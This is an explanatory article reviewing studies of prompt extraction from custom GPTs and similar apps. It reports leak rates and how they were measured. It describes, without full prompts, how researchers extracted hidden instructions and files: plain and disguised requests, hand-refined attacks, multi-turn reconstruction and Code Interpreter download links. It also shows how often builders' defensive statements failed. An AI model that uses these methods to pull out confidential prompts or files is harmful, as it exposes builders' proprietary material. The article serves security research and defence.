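# How often custom GPTs and other prompt-built applications leak their instructions and files

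## What a custom GPT contains and how a leak is counted

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that a user has configured for a particular job, such as marking essays or planning trips, and can publish for others. OpenAI introduced the feature in November 2023 and opened a marketplace for public GPTs, the GPT Store, in January 2024. Other companies' platforms host similar applications, including Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. These applications differ from one another mostly in the hidden instructions their builders wrote, often called a system prompt, and any files the builders uploaded. Researchers soon began asking the applications to reveal both. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first leak rate, 97.2% for instructions, and much larger tests followed. OpenAI has since announced on its help page *GPTs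 in ChatGPT* that it plans to retire custom GPTs.

### What the builder fills in

Building a GPT takes no programming. In *Introducing GPTs*, its launch announcement, OpenAI compared the process to starting a conversation. The GPT's settings are kept in a form, which OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* describes field by field. The name, short description and example questions are public, but the instructions are not. The instructions tell the model what to do, what tone to take and what to avoid in every conversation. The builder can also attach up to 20 knowledge files of up to 512 MB each. OpenAI recommends using these files for reference material, such as handbooks, and putting rules of behavior in the instructions.

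The builder then chooses tools. Built-in tools include web search, image generation and Code Interpreter, which runs code in an isolated workspace that also holds the GPT's knowledge files. An action connects the GPT to an outside service. To add one, the builder supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of the requests the service accepts and the data each one needs. If a user of a travel GPT asks about tomorrow's weather, the model picks the matching request from the schema, fills in the city and date, and uses the service's reply in its answer.

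Few GPTs use every available feature. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) examined the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the GPT Store. More than three quarters used a built-in tool and about a third had an action, but only five had knowledge files. Roughly one in eleven had only instructions.

### How the instructions reach the model

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, again and again, until it has written a reply. The builder's instructions have to enter that sequence somehow. When a user writes, the platform joins the hidden instructions *p* to the user's message *q*, and the model *f* produces the response *r*. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, write this as

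r = f(p + q)

where the plus sign means that one text follows the other. Suppose *p* limits a GPT to cheerful answers about cooking and *q* asks how long to boil rice. The user sees a cheerful answer about rice and never sees *p*. But the model has read *p* as text, just as it has read *q*, and what it can read it can repeat. If *q* asks about the instructions instead of the rice, nothing in the formula keeps *p* out of *r*.

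Many models receive markers showing where the instructions end and the user's message begins, but the markers are part of the same sequence as the text. For example, the format that OpenAI publishes for its open-weight models turns a whole conversation into one run of tokens. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested models with and without such a boundary, using prompts whose text they already knew. They recovered at least 90% of the text for 95.2% of the prompts given to Llama-2-chat-70B and 86.0% of those given to GPT-4, which both have the boundary, and for 93.5% of those given to one version of Vicuna-33B, which lacks it.

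The remaining protections are training and filtering. OpenAI trains its models to follow what *Sharing the latest Model Spec* calls a chain of command, in which the platform's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. A builder can use this ranking by adding a defensive statement, a sentence telling the model not to reveal its instructions or files. But the protection is a learned tendency, and it works only if the model treats the user's message as a request for the secret, which it may not do when the request is disguised as another task.

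A filter works outside the model, comparing each reply with the instructions and blocking it if they overlap. Zhang and colleagues simulated a strict filter that returned nothing whenever a reply shared five consecutive words with the prompt. Plain requests for the prompt then failed every time on the three models they tried. When they asked for the text in an altered form, the filter still stopped almost everything on the small model Alpaca-7B, but they recovered between 68% and 80% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B. The more capable model was better at altering the text as asked, so progress in the models may not solve the problem.

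OpenAI puts the same opening before every custom GPT's instructions. In it, OpenAI tells the model that it is a version of ChatGPT customized for a specific use, gives the GPT's name, and introduces the instructions that follow. Someone trying to extract the instructions therefore knows how the hidden text begins, which is usually not the case with hidden text, and can point the model to that place.

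The opening is also useful to researchers, because a reply that reproduces it suggests that the model is copying its hidden text rather than describing itself in its own words. Wei and Xue used this as an automatic check across 10,000 GPTs, but the check is rough. Yu and colleagues show a reply that reproduces OpenAI's opening and stops before the builder's text begins. Some of Wei and Xue's requests also quoted the start of the opening, so a model could have echoed those words from the request.

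### Who wants what kept secret

Writing the instructions is often most of the work of building a custom GPT, and anyone who obtains them can rebuild it. The files may be even more sensitive. OpenAI's training material for builders suggests uploading "proprietary documents like policies, procedures, and FAQs". Some builders don't mind disclosure, and many never write a defensive statement. A test that only counts leaks treats their GPTs the same as those whose builders tried to hide something.

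Users have reasons to want to see the instructions. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial AI products and found that about 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against the user, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 users, who overwhelmingly wanted to know more about the instructions behind the systems they use. Users want their own side of the conversation kept private. OpenAI states that builders cannot view individual chats, although an action may send parts of a message to an outside service.

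The platform needs the trust of both groups. Neumann and colleagues list legitimate reasons for keeping instructions secret: it protects proprietary methods, makes it harder to write messages that override the instructions, and keeps users from finding a way around safety rules. Lin and colleagues accept part of this case. They propose that independent auditors review and certify the instructions without publishing them, which would give users some assurance. Such audits would not keep the instructions confidential if the GPT reveals them to anyone who asks.

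### What moves the extraction rate

The extraction rate is the share of tested applications that leaked their instructions or files within the number of tries allowed. The rate depends on which applications the researchers sample, how many tries they allow, what they count as success, and how they rule out text that the model made up.

Studies have sampled GPTs in very different ways. Yu and colleagues took 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 from an online directory. Wu and colleagues took the store's top-ranked GPTs. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, drew a random 5% from a collection of 349,000 GPTs and tested the 14,904 that were still in the store. A random sample is the right way to estimate what share of all GPTs leak, but it gives a rarely used GPT the same weight as one with millions of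 conversations. A top-ranked sample therefore better represents the GPTs that people actually use. Wei and Xue took a middle course, sampling from three bands of GPTs grouped by number of conversations.

The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose one try succeeds with probability *s*, and each try is independent of the others. All *n* tries then fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

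1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a single try has a 50% chance of success (*s* = 0.5), at least one of three tries will succeed 87.5% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 99.9% of the time. If *s* is 0.1, the figures are 27% and 65%. A GPT that refuses nine times out of ten will therefore probably pass a three-try test but probably fail a ten-try test. Yu and colleagues allowed three tries for each attack, and Wei and Xue allowed up to ten in each phase of theirs.

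Extra tries can also make a test stricter. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, sent each of their queries ten times to 1,200 applications. When they could not confirm a suspected leak with the developer, they counted it only if it appeared in at least seven of the ten replies. A query that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only about a 17% chance of succeeding seven or more times.

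In practice, repeated tries are not independent. Wu and colleagues noticed that a GPT that had recognized one attack was more likely to refuse similar ones later in the same chat, so they started a new chat for every attempt. Applications also differ in how easily they leak. If half of them leak every time and the other half never do, the average success rate for a single try is one half, but ten tries on each application will make no more of them leak than one try would.

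Some defended GPTs leak only after repeated attempts. Yu and colleagues gave each of four experienced attackers from their own team ten tries at each of four test GPTs with defensive statements. Of the 16 runs, 13 succeeded, but only four did so within the first three tries. The attackers wrote their own requests, so skill as well as repetition explains the difference.

Then there is the question of what to call a success. Zhang and colleagues used two tests. The exact one requires every sentence of the real prompt to appear word for word in the extracted text. The looser one finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, and requires it to cover at least 90% of the real prompt:

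LCS(p, g) / |p| ≥ 0.9

Here *g* is the extracted text, LCS is the length of that longest shared series, and |p| is the length of the prompt in tokens. On Llama-2-chat-7B, 44.6% of the prompts passed the exact test and 87.0% passed the looser one, based on the same extracted texts.

Neither test works on a stranger's GPT, because both require *p*. Researchers studying published GPTs have judged the replies instead. Ogundoyin and colleagues scored each GPT 1 if its response counted as vulnerable and 0 if not. Wu and colleagues counted a success when the GPT output its instructions as requested. For the most resistant GPTs, Wei and Xue also counted instructions they had pieced together over a multi-turn conversation, if a GPT built from those instructions answered much like the original. Such a match is good evidence that someone could copy the GPT's behavior, but it does not show that the GPT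 disclosed the text of its instructions.

### Ruling out invented text

A model asked for its instructions may make some up. A good language model can write convincing instructions for a GPT called "Essay Marker", but they may not match the real ones. To catch this, a researcher needs the real instructions, which builders seldom publish.

In some cases, however, researchers can compare an extracted prompt with the original. *PLeak* (2024) compares the original instructions of some Poe applications with the reconstructed ones, and many of the differences are slight, such as a corrected grammatical error. xAI has published the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and *Just Ask* (2026) reports an extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast with a similarity in meaning of 0.89 to the official text. But a published prompt can go out of date. When Zhang and colleagues compared their extractions from Anthropic's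 Claude 3 Sonnet with a public version, three sentences were consistently missing and one was extra. The extractions agreed with each other, so the researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime.

Researchers can also build the target themselves. For *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025), they created Poe bots with knowledge files they had chosen, so they knew exactly what a genuine leak would contain. Wu and colleagues rebuilt GPTs with known instructions, attacked them, and recovered accurate information about their tools and files. Such tests show that a method can retrieve real content, which is some reason to trust it elsewhere, but they cannot confirm that a particular text taken from someone else's GPT is genuine.

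The best evidence that an output matches the real system prompt is the developer's confirmation. Yang and colleagues asked developers whose contact details they could find whether the output matched. When this wasn't feasible, they relied on repetition, using the seven-out-of-ten rule, and counted a leak only if two researchers confirmed it after reading the logs separately.

Repeating an extraction helps show whether the text is real, because a model copying a fixed text will produce much the same thing each time, while one inventing a text will tend to vary. Zhang and colleagues tested this against known prompts. They trained a second model to estimate, from the agreement among several extractions, how much of the real prompt each one contained. Its high-confidence matches were correct more than 90% of the time for every model compared except Alpaca-7B, where about 80% were correct. Wei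 and Xue applied the same reasoning to 500 of the GPTs they studied, extracting the instructions three times with different requests. For 80.5% of these GPTs, the versions were more than 90% alike on three measures of similarity. Many of the less consistent results mixed the builder's instructions with OpenAI's own text about tools.

Agreement between repeated extractions is weaker evidence that the extracted text is complete. A stable paraphrase would pass a test that checks only for consistent meaning, and a model can omit the same passage every time. Wei and Xue found something similar in GPTs that revealed the rest of their instructions but omitted the defensive statement.

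## The first tests, November 2023 to 2024

OpenAI launched custom GPTs on November 6, 2023, and users soon noticed that many of them revealed their builders' files. On November 10, The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs could be leaking your sensitive data* (2023) reported that a user only had to ask. The reporter got the file from his own GPT with a single request. If a GPT refused, insisting could help.

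Levels.fyi, a website that analyzes pay at technology companies, was one of the first builders to find out that users could download a GPT's files. It had uploaded a spreadsheet of salaries so that its GPT could draw charts, and users downloaded the spreadsheet. Zuhayeer Musa, who built the GPT, wrote in a post reproduced in InfoQ's *Custom GPTs from OpenAI May Leak Sensitive Information* (2024) that the spreadsheet held only a limited subset of the company's data. The GPT was supposed to disclose some of that data when answering questions about salaries, but anyone who downloaded the whole spreadsheet could load it into a rival product.

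Instructions were just as easy to get. Tech.co reported that a user on X had obtained a GPT's full instructions with a plain request. After Caitlin Hathaway, a search-engine specialist, published a GPT for reviewing web content, a stranger wrote to warn her that its instructions were readable. She then looked at some high-ranking GPTs and found that many had no knowledge files and many had only a couple of sentences of instructions, so some builders would have lost little if theirs leaked.

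Alex Polyakov, chief executive of the security firm Adversa AI, repeatedly asked a GPT made for Shopify's app store about its documents until it revealed what Gizmodo (2023) called its source code. He told Gizmodo that most builders were "just regular people" who probably trusted OpenAI to keep their data safe, and warned that anyone who obtained a GPT's configuration could essentially copy it. OpenAI patched the flaws that Adversa AI reported, according to InfoQ, but other requests still worked.

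In *Exploring GPTs* (November 15, 2023), the programmer Simon Willison thought that patches would not be enough and that anything a builder adds to a GPT would eventually leak to a persistent user. Code Interpreter works in the same space that holds the knowledge files, so a user can ask it for a download link. Turning it off would not fully protect a document, since the GPT is meant to quote from the document and a patient user could piece the text together from the quotations.

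Willison advised builders to publish their instructions, as he did with his own, and asked OpenAI to let users view the instructions of any GPT. He didn't want to use a GPT whose instructions he couldn't read, because a stranger could have put anything in them. But OpenAI had hinted that it would share revenue with builders, and Willison disliked the implication that their instructions were valuable and that OpenAI would protect them.

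All of this evidence was anecdotal. People post about GPTs that leak their files but seldom about ones that don't, so nobody could tell from the posts whether most GPTs leaked or only the carelessly built ones.

### 216 GPTs and three tries

Yu and colleagues reported the first leak rate later in November and presented the work in 2024 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested the 16 GPTs from OpenAI and 200 from other builders, with up to three tries each, and gave separate results for GPTs with and without Code Interpreter. The table shows their counts and an exact 95% confidence interval for each.

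| What they tried to extract | GPTs tested | GPTs that leaked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Code Interpreter off | 96 | 90 | 93.8% | 87% to 98% |
| Instructions, Code Interpreter on | 120 | 120 | 100% | 97% to 100% |
| Instructions, all GPTs | 216 | 210 | 97.2% | 94% to 99% |
| Files | 24 | 24 | 100% | 86% to 100% |

All six GPTs that did not leak their instructions had Code Interpreter off. If the tool made no difference, the chance of all six having it off would be about 0.7%, so this is unlikely to be luck. But the builders may have differed in other ways. For example, someone who turns off a tool to protect a GPT might also write a defensive statement.

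The result for files sounds stronger than it is. Suppose that a fraction *x* of all GPTs with files would leak them. The chance that 24 GPTs picked at random would all leak is then

x²⁴

If 90% of GPTs leaked their files, the chance that all 24 GPTs in a random sample would leak is 8%. If 86% did, the chance is about 2.5%, which is the cutoff for the exact 95% interval. The interval therefore reaches down to about 86%, so 24 leaks out of 24 are compatible with one GPT in seven keeping its files. The interval also assumes a random sample, but Yu and colleagues took their GPTs from OpenAI and a single directory.

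Even at the lower ends of these intervals, most GPTs leaked. An attacker needed at most three tries and only an ordinary user's access.

### A defensive statement against four experts

Many builders had written no defensive statement, so the high rate did not show whether one would help. Yu and colleagues tested this on four GPTs of their own. Two had secret instructions and two had a secret file, and Code Interpreter was on for only one GPT in each pair. The defensive statement told the model never to reveal the secret and to answer any request for it with "Sorry, bro! Not possible." Four experts then had ten tries at each GPT.

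At least one expert got past the defensive statement on each of the four GPTs. All four experts obtained the file from both GPTs that had one, and they all obtained the instructions when Code Interpreter was on. When it was off, three of them failed to get the instructions in ten tries, and the fourth succeeded only on the ninth.

That is one success in 39 tries. If each further try had the same chance of success, independently of the rest, an attacker would have about a 93% chance of getting the instructions within 100 tries. This estimate is rough, because it rests on a single success and attackers learn as they go. It still supports Yu and colleagues' warning that a defensive statement gives too little protection against someone with more than ten tries. With Code Interpreter off, though, the statement made the experts work far harder than they had on most GPTs in the main test.

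Code Interpreter gave the experts more ways to disguise a request. They could give the GPT a task that used the secret text, such as a calculation, and the GPT would reveal the text while doing it. The defensive statement covered requests to reveal the text, but the model did not always treat these tasks as such requests.

The defensive statement in the file GPTs had a simpler gap because it covered the file but not the instructions. In some runs, when an expert asked for the instructions, the GPT also disclosed the file, treating it as part of them. Protecting only the most valuable item can therefore fail when someone asks for something else.

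Yu and colleagues also found that one kind of request worked on all four GPTs with almost no change in wording. Ten tries may have been a fair measure of how hard it was to find such a request, but once someone shares it, the next attacker can start with it. A GPT that looks safe after a day of testing may be much less safe a month later, even if neither the GPT nor the model has changed.

They advised builders to turn off Code Interpreter unless the GPT needed it, and to keep confidential material out of the instructions and files.

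### How leaks fit with other attacks

By the end of 2023 there were more than 30,000 public GPTs, and OpenAI was about to open its store. In *Opening A Pandora's Box*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined what else could go wrong in three cases: a malicious builder attacking users, a malicious user attacking a GPT or its other users, and a builder and user working together to spread harmful material. They checked each case against STRIDE, a 1999 checklist of six types of security threat, including tampering and information disclosure.

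Tao and colleagues identified 26 routes of attack and showed that 19 were at least partly feasible on OpenAI's platform. The 26 routes come from 15 techniques, about half of which are counted more than once because they would work for more than one kind of attacker. The researchers did not fully test some routes because doing so could have damaged a live system. Most of the 26 do not involve leaks. In one demonstration, a GPT meant to correct grammar inserted an insult into the user's email. These are counts of possible kinds of attack, so they cannot be compared with the 97.2% of GPTs that leaked.

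Tao and colleagues did find leaks, however, and showed instructions and files they had taken from public GPTs. They also described how a leak could harm people other than the builder. Some GPTs rewrite a user's question before searching the web. An attacker who has read the instructions knows how the GPT rewrites questions and can design a malicious website to appear in the results. The GPT may then send other users there, although its builder did nothing wrong.

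Tao and colleagues attributed the leaks to a lack of separation between the builder's material and the user's. Both sets of files sat in the same workspace, and the builder's instructions reached the model together with the user's messages. The researchers compared this to the von Neumann computer design, in which programs and data share one memory, and suggested moving toward the Harvard design, which stores them separately.

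OpenAI could probably protect files by storing them where the user's code cannot reach them. Instructions are harder to isolate because the model has to read them alongside the user's message to apply them.

### A thousand GPTs from the store

OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024 and said users had created more than three million GPTs. Many were private. The largest outside directory listed just under 800,000 in March, far too many to test by hand. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, wrote scripts that sent attack prompts to 1,000 GPTs.

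Su and colleagues reported that 920 of the 1,000 GPTs leaked their instructions and 412 leaked their files. In two other attacks, a user's message could make 946 of the GPTs abandon their task and follow a new order, and 773 produced content that their rules were meant to prevent. The GPTs leaked their instructions more often than they broke their content rules, possibly because OpenAI had trained the model harder on those rules or because the researchers' requests for instructions were better.

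In choosing the 1,000 GPTs, they favored ones with plenty of usage data and with features for analyzing data, running code and handling files, because those features seemed most closely tied to the risks. This makes the sample a poor guide to the average GPT. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that GPTs that run code leak more readily, so a random sample might have had a lower leak rate.

The 92% also depends on what Su and colleagues counted as a leak, which they judged from the replies. Two examples they print contain only text written by OpenAI. One gives the standard opening that precedes every custom GPT's instructions and then breaks off. The other identifies the model as ChatGPT and continues with OpenAI's rules for generating images. If they counted many replies of this kind, the true rate for builders' instructions is lower than 92%.

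The 41.2% for files is a share of all 1,000 GPTs, including any that had no files to leak. Su and colleagues do not say how many had files, but if 500 did, the rate among them would be 82%. The figure therefore does not conflict with the 24 leaks out of 24 that Yu and colleagues found, and it does not show that most builders had protected their files.

Su and colleagues say that the GPTs that resisted the file attack had all been set by their builders to block users from running code. This agrees with the earlier advice to turn Code Interpreter off. But the finding is odd because the sample was selected partly for running code, and some of the 588 GPTs that leaked no files may have had no files to leak.

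Su and colleagues also found a leak that no individual builder could prevent. OpenAI separated different users' workspaces, but GPTs that one user had open at the same time shared a workspace. When they opened several GPTs with files one after another, they could see the files of all of them from the last one. An attacker could therefore use a badly protected GPT, or build one, to read the files of a well-protected GPT.

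Su and colleagues don't say how often this happened, and it may have depended on timing. Tao and colleagues had checked the workspace's identifier in separate conversations by the same user and found a different one each time. The two findings could both be right if OpenAI reused a workspace only for GPTs opened within a short time of each other, or if it changed how it assigned workspaces between the two studies. If users' workspaces were separate, that would also cast doubt on one of Tao and colleagues' attacks, in which one user alters a GPT's file and other users then get wrong answers.

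### The 10,000 most popular GPTs

The largest survey of this period first appeared in February 2024, and its researchers later extended it to cover ten months and three stores. They automatically collected the public details of GPTs, then tried to extract the hidden configurations of the 10,000 most popular ones, using a three-level strategy aimed at instructions, knowledge files and actions (connections to outside services). They could access nearly 90% of the instructions. Files were harder to get, and the details of actions were the hardest.

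Popularity matters because more than 80% of GPTs in both OpenAI's store and the directory GPTStore.AI had fewer than 100 conversations. A sample of the whole store would consist mainly of these, and a high leak rate might only mean that people abandon their experiments without protecting them. The 10,000 most popular GPTs, which included the ones people actually used, also leaked.

After Yu and colleagues tested 216 GPTs from the first weeks, other researchers used different requests on much larger samples and kept finding that around nine GPTs in ten leaked their instructions. These surveys made it unlikely that the early sample was unrepresentative, or that builders had learned to prevent leaks once the store opened. Ogundoyin and colleagues later found rates between 89% and 95% in each of seven store categories, from image generation to programming.

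The researchers could not check the results for all 10,000 GPTs against the real instructions, so they picked three GPTs at random and built a replica of each from the extracted text. They asked each original, its replica and an unrelated GPT with a similar name and purpose the same two questions, then scored how closely the answers matched the original's, with 1 as the maximum. When asked what the GPT did, the replicas scored between 0.82 and 0.87, and the similar GPTs between 0.17 and 0.42. When asked for the instructions, the replicas scored between 0.98 and 1, and the similar GPTs no more than 0.35.

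The second comparison is useful because the researchers knew what instructions the replicas had. A near-perfect score suggests that their request returned real instructions rather than invented ones. However, the score is based on which words appear and how often, ignoring their order, so even a score of 1 does not guarantee identical text. The comparison also covered only three GPTs, which is little evidence that the results from 10,000 are accurate.

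The researchers also repeated the extraction every week on the 500 top-ranked GPTs, which let them see whether builders were improving their defenses. The table covers only the GPTs that stayed in the top 500 throughout.

| | After 9 weeks (May 2024) | After 21 weeks (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTs in every weekly list | 317 | 196 |
| Leaked their instructions every time | 229 (72%) | 110 (56%) |
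| Never leaked them | 44 (14%) | 12 (6%) |
| Leaked at first but not later | 10 (3%) | 36 (18%) |

Chance could produce much of the fall from 72% to 56%, even if defenses had not improved. If every GPT had a constant 97% chance of leaking each week, about 76% would leak in all of nine weekly tests, but only 53% would leak in all of 21. The share that never leaked also fell, which one would not expect if defenses were simply getting better. The 36 GPTs that leaked at first and later stopped are better evidence of improvement, and the researchers took them as a sign that some builders had tightened their security.

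Some builders were certainly trying to protect their instructions. On March 20, seven of the top 500 GPTs answered the extraction request with "Sorry, bro! Not possible.", the stock refusal that Yu and colleagues had used in their test GPTs. The refusal stopped the survey's automated requests, but all four experts had got past a defensive statement containing it when Code Interpreter was on.

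## Tests on 10,000 and more GPTs in 2025

In 2025 two teams published tests that show how much effort it takes to make a GPT leak. Ogundoyin and colleagues sent each GPT in a random sample a single request for its instructions. Wei and Xue, working with Kaifa Zhao and Ming Fan, kept attacking each GPT in their sample until it leaked or they ran out of methods. Wei and Xue's team published in June, a month after Ogundoyin's, but ran its tests between July and October 2024.

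### A single request to each GPT

Ogundoyin and colleagues drew their 5% sample from BeeTrove, a public list of 349,000 GPTs that its creator had collected from OpenAI's store by March 2024. About one in nine of the 16,717 GPTs they drew had since disappeared, which left 14,904. OpenAI's message limits kept them from testing the whole list. *Unsafe by Design?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), the version they presented at a privacy workshop in October 2025, estimates that sending even one message to every GPT would have taken about a year and a half.

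The GPTs in the sample dated from the first three months after launch, but people were still using some of them. Their conversations totaled 2.5 million in March 2024 and almost 18 million in February 2025.

The researchers sent each GPT the same plain request for its instructions, along with six requests that tested for other weaknesses. They judged whether a GPT had leaked its instructions without comparing its reply with a second extraction, so they could have counted convincing but made-up instructions as a leak. They also do not explain how they scored a reply that contained only OpenAI's standard opening. The table gives their counts by store category.

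| Category | GPTs counted | Leaked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 384 | 366 | 95.3% |
| Productivity | 769 | 725 | 94.3% |
| Education | 913 | 852 | 93.3% |
| No category | 200 | 186 | 93.0% |
| Research and analysis | 578 | 537 | 92.9% |
| Other | 200 | 185 | 92.5% |
| Writing | 465 | 429 | 92.3% |
| Lifestyle | 947 | 868 | 91.7% |
| Image generation | 192 | 170 | 88.5% |
| All | 4,648 | 4,318 | 92.9% |

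The total covers only 4,648 of the 14,904 GPTs in the sample. More than two thirds of the sample had no category or belonged to "Other", and the researchers counted only 200 GPTs from each of these two groups (the 100 most popular, the 50 least popular and 50 chosen at random). If each 200 is typical of its group, weighting the groups by their real size changes the result only slightly, to 92.8%.

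Both versions of the paper give the leak rate as 92.20% in the abstract and 92.90% in the main text. The counts support 92.90%, so the other figure is probably a typing error. The difference matters little, because the sampling error with 4,648 GPTs is about 0.7 percentage points either way.

The categories differ only a little. Image generators leaked least, with 22 of the 192 keeping their instructions secret, compared with about 14 predicted by the average rate. A difference of about eight GPTs is too small to support much of an explanation.

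Ogundoyin and colleagues also examined whether popular GPTs were better protected. Because bots can inflate a GPT's conversation count, the researchers measured popularity by combining that count with the number of reviews, the total stars and the average rating. They then split each category into the most popular 35%, the middle 30% and the least popular 35%. In some categories, between 95% and 100% of the least popular group leaked. They concluded that less popular GPTs were generally more vulnerable, although a large share of the most popular group leaked too.

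Their top 35%, however, mixes heavily used GPTs with some that few people had tried. For example, a productivity GPT with 300 conversations and five reviews, all five stars, ranked ninth out of 769. The earlier survey of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, in which nearly 90% leaked their instructions, is better evidence about the ones people use.

The GPTs did refuse some of the other requests. A well-known jailbreak, in which the user tells the model to play a character without rules, worked on only 6% of them. OpenAI had probably trained its models to recognize it. Training a model to protect its instructions may be harder, because users have many innocent reasons to ask it to repeat or rework earlier text.

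The researchers sent the same seven requests to eight uncustomized OpenAI models, and none leaked instructions. They took the overall results as evidence that customizing a model makes it more vulnerable. The comparison shows little about this attack, because an ordinary ChatGPT conversation contains no builder's instructions to leak.

To prevent leaks, Ogundoyin and colleagues advise builders to put important instructions in the platform's dedicated system message instead of in text that users can see. Builders of custom GPTs already do this when they fill in the instructions field, and the instructions leak anyway. The researchers also suggest keeping sensitive data on an outside service, which is more useful because a GPT cannot leak data it has never received.

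### Three phases of rising effort

Wei and Xue sampled from a list of 100,000 GPTs they had gathered from an outside directory in June 2024. They sorted the list into three bands (fewer than 100 conversations, 100 to 1,000, and more than 1,000) and drew 10,000 GPTs in total, aiming for a balanced mix. Since most GPTs in the store were in the lowest band, a balanced sample contains more busy GPTs than a random one would.

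A script opened each GPT in a browser, sent a request and searched the reply for OpenAI's standard opening. If the opening was missing, the script tried again, up to ten times in each phase. In the first phase, the researchers asked openly for the instructions. They insisted on the exact text because models often answer such requests with a summary.

If a GPT did not reveal its instructions in the first phase, the script disguised the request as a different task in the second. If that failed, the researchers rewrote the requests by hand, adapting them to the GPT's replies. In the third phase, they asked the GPT about its work over several turns and reconstructed its instructions from its answers.

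| Method | GPTs attacked | Successes | Success rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10,000 | 9,515 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Disguised requests, sent by script | 485 | 161 | 33.2% | 96.8% |
| Disguised requests, refined by hand | 324 | 217 | 67.0% | 98.9% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 107 | 54 (approximate) | 50.5% | 99.5% |

Wei and Xue report a total of 98.8% before the last step, but their counts come to 98.9%. They seem to have truncated 95.15% and 3.78% to one decimal place before adding them.

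The 98.9% figure combines attacks that require very different levels of skill. Anyone who can type a question could have got the instructions of the first 95% of GPTs. The next 3.8% required a disguised request, and for more than half of these someone had to study the GPT's refusals and write a better one. A rival who wants the instructions of one particular GPT might do that, but someone collecting them by the thousand probably wouldn't, and would miss few by skipping the difficult GPTs.

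Wei and Xue also tried to replace this manual work with a program that searches for effective strings of tokens. The strings it produced were often nonsensical, and the GPTs could not understand them.

The two papers together suggest that extra tries matter less than one might expect. Suppose that every GPT had a 92.9% chance of leaking at each plain request, which is the rate Ogundoyin and colleagues found with one. The chance that a GPT would survive ten independent requests would then be

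0.071¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

and almost certainly none of the 10,000 would have reached the second phase. In fact 485 did. Most GPTs seem to leak almost immediately, while a small minority refuse plain requests consistently. Against that minority, a better request works where repetition does not.

These rates are close to the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues had extracted instructions from 97.2% of the GPTs they tested within three tries. Differences in requests, samples and scoring could easily explain the gaps, and could also make a modest improvement in OpenAI's defenses hard to detect, so the figures do not show a trend.

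The 54 successes in the last row are weaker evidence than the rest because they depend on how closely an imitation GPT's answers matched the original's. Two answers by the same original GPT averaged 0.81 for similarity in meaning, with a standard deviation of 0.15. An imitation could pass with a score one standard deviation below that average, about 0.66. A GPT built from the public description alone might have done as well, but Wei and Xue report no such comparison. The 98.9% is therefore the better figure for disclosed instructions.

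### Checking 500 GPTs for invented text

Wei and Xue extracted the instructions of 500 randomly chosen GPTs three times, using two plain requests and one disguised request, to detect invented text.

They compared the texts in several ways. Jaccard similarity measures how much of the vocabulary two texts share. If *A* and *B* are the sets of tokens in the two texts, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

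that is, the number of tokens found in both, divided by the number found in either. It ignores order. Suppose one extraction reads "Answer questions about French cooking in a cheerful tone" and another reads "Answer questions in a cheerful tone about French cooking". Counting each word as a token, their Jaccard similarity is 1. The longest shared series of words in the same order has only six of the nine words, so a measure based on order gives 0.67. A third measure, which uses a language model to compare meaning, would give a score close to 1.

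For 80.5% of the 500 GPTs, the average similarity exceeded 0.9 on all three measures. The researchers also checked whether one text contained the whole of the other, but a single changed letter can lower this fourth measure from 1 to 0.

Counting only the GPTs that passed this check would lower the leak rate for plain requests from 95% to about 77%. The true rate is probably much closer to 95%, because most of the less consistent texts did contain the builder's instructions, mixed with OpenAI's own text.

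But the check cannot detect a GPT that outputs only OpenAI's opening every time. Wei and Xue mention that many GPTs had instructions only a few characters long, and for these, two extractions could also agree closely even if one left out everything the builder wrote.

They repeated the check on the 161 GPTs that had leaked in response to the scripted disguised requests. Of these, 148 scored above 0.9 for meaning, but only 114 did for shared vocabulary and 111 for word order. Many had apparently given the same content in different words. This would hardly matter to someone copying the GPT, but it makes the text less reliable for studying exactly how builders worded their defenses.

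Of the 217 GPTs that leaked only in response to hand-refined requests, the researchers tested 50 by building imitations. The imitations' answers resembled the originals' answers almost as closely as the originals' answers resembled each other.

### Whether defensive statements helped

Wei and Xue used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to find defensive statements in the instructions they had extracted. They found such statements in 2,157 GPTs, or 21.6% of the sample. Of these, 1,672 (77.5%) leaked their instructions in response to plain requests, 161 (7.5%) to scripted disguised requests and 217 (10.1%) to hand-refined ones. They approximately reconstructed the instructions of another 54 (2.5%) and got nothing useful from the remaining 53 (2.5%).

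The 2,157 GPTs counted as having defensive statements include some that never leaked their instructions, so Wei and Xue could not have read those statements. The last four groups add up to 485, the number of GPTs that resisted plain requests. This means Wei and Xue counted every resistant GPT as having a defensive statement, including 107 whose original instructions they had never seen. They appear to have inferred the statement from the refusal.

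That classification makes defensive statements look more effective than the evidence shows. The researchers had not read all the instructions, and they counted every GPT that resisted a plain request as having a defensive statement. The 7,843 GPTs counted as having none therefore all leaked to a plain request by definition.

One can estimate how much this matters by assuming the opposite, that none of the 107 had a statement:

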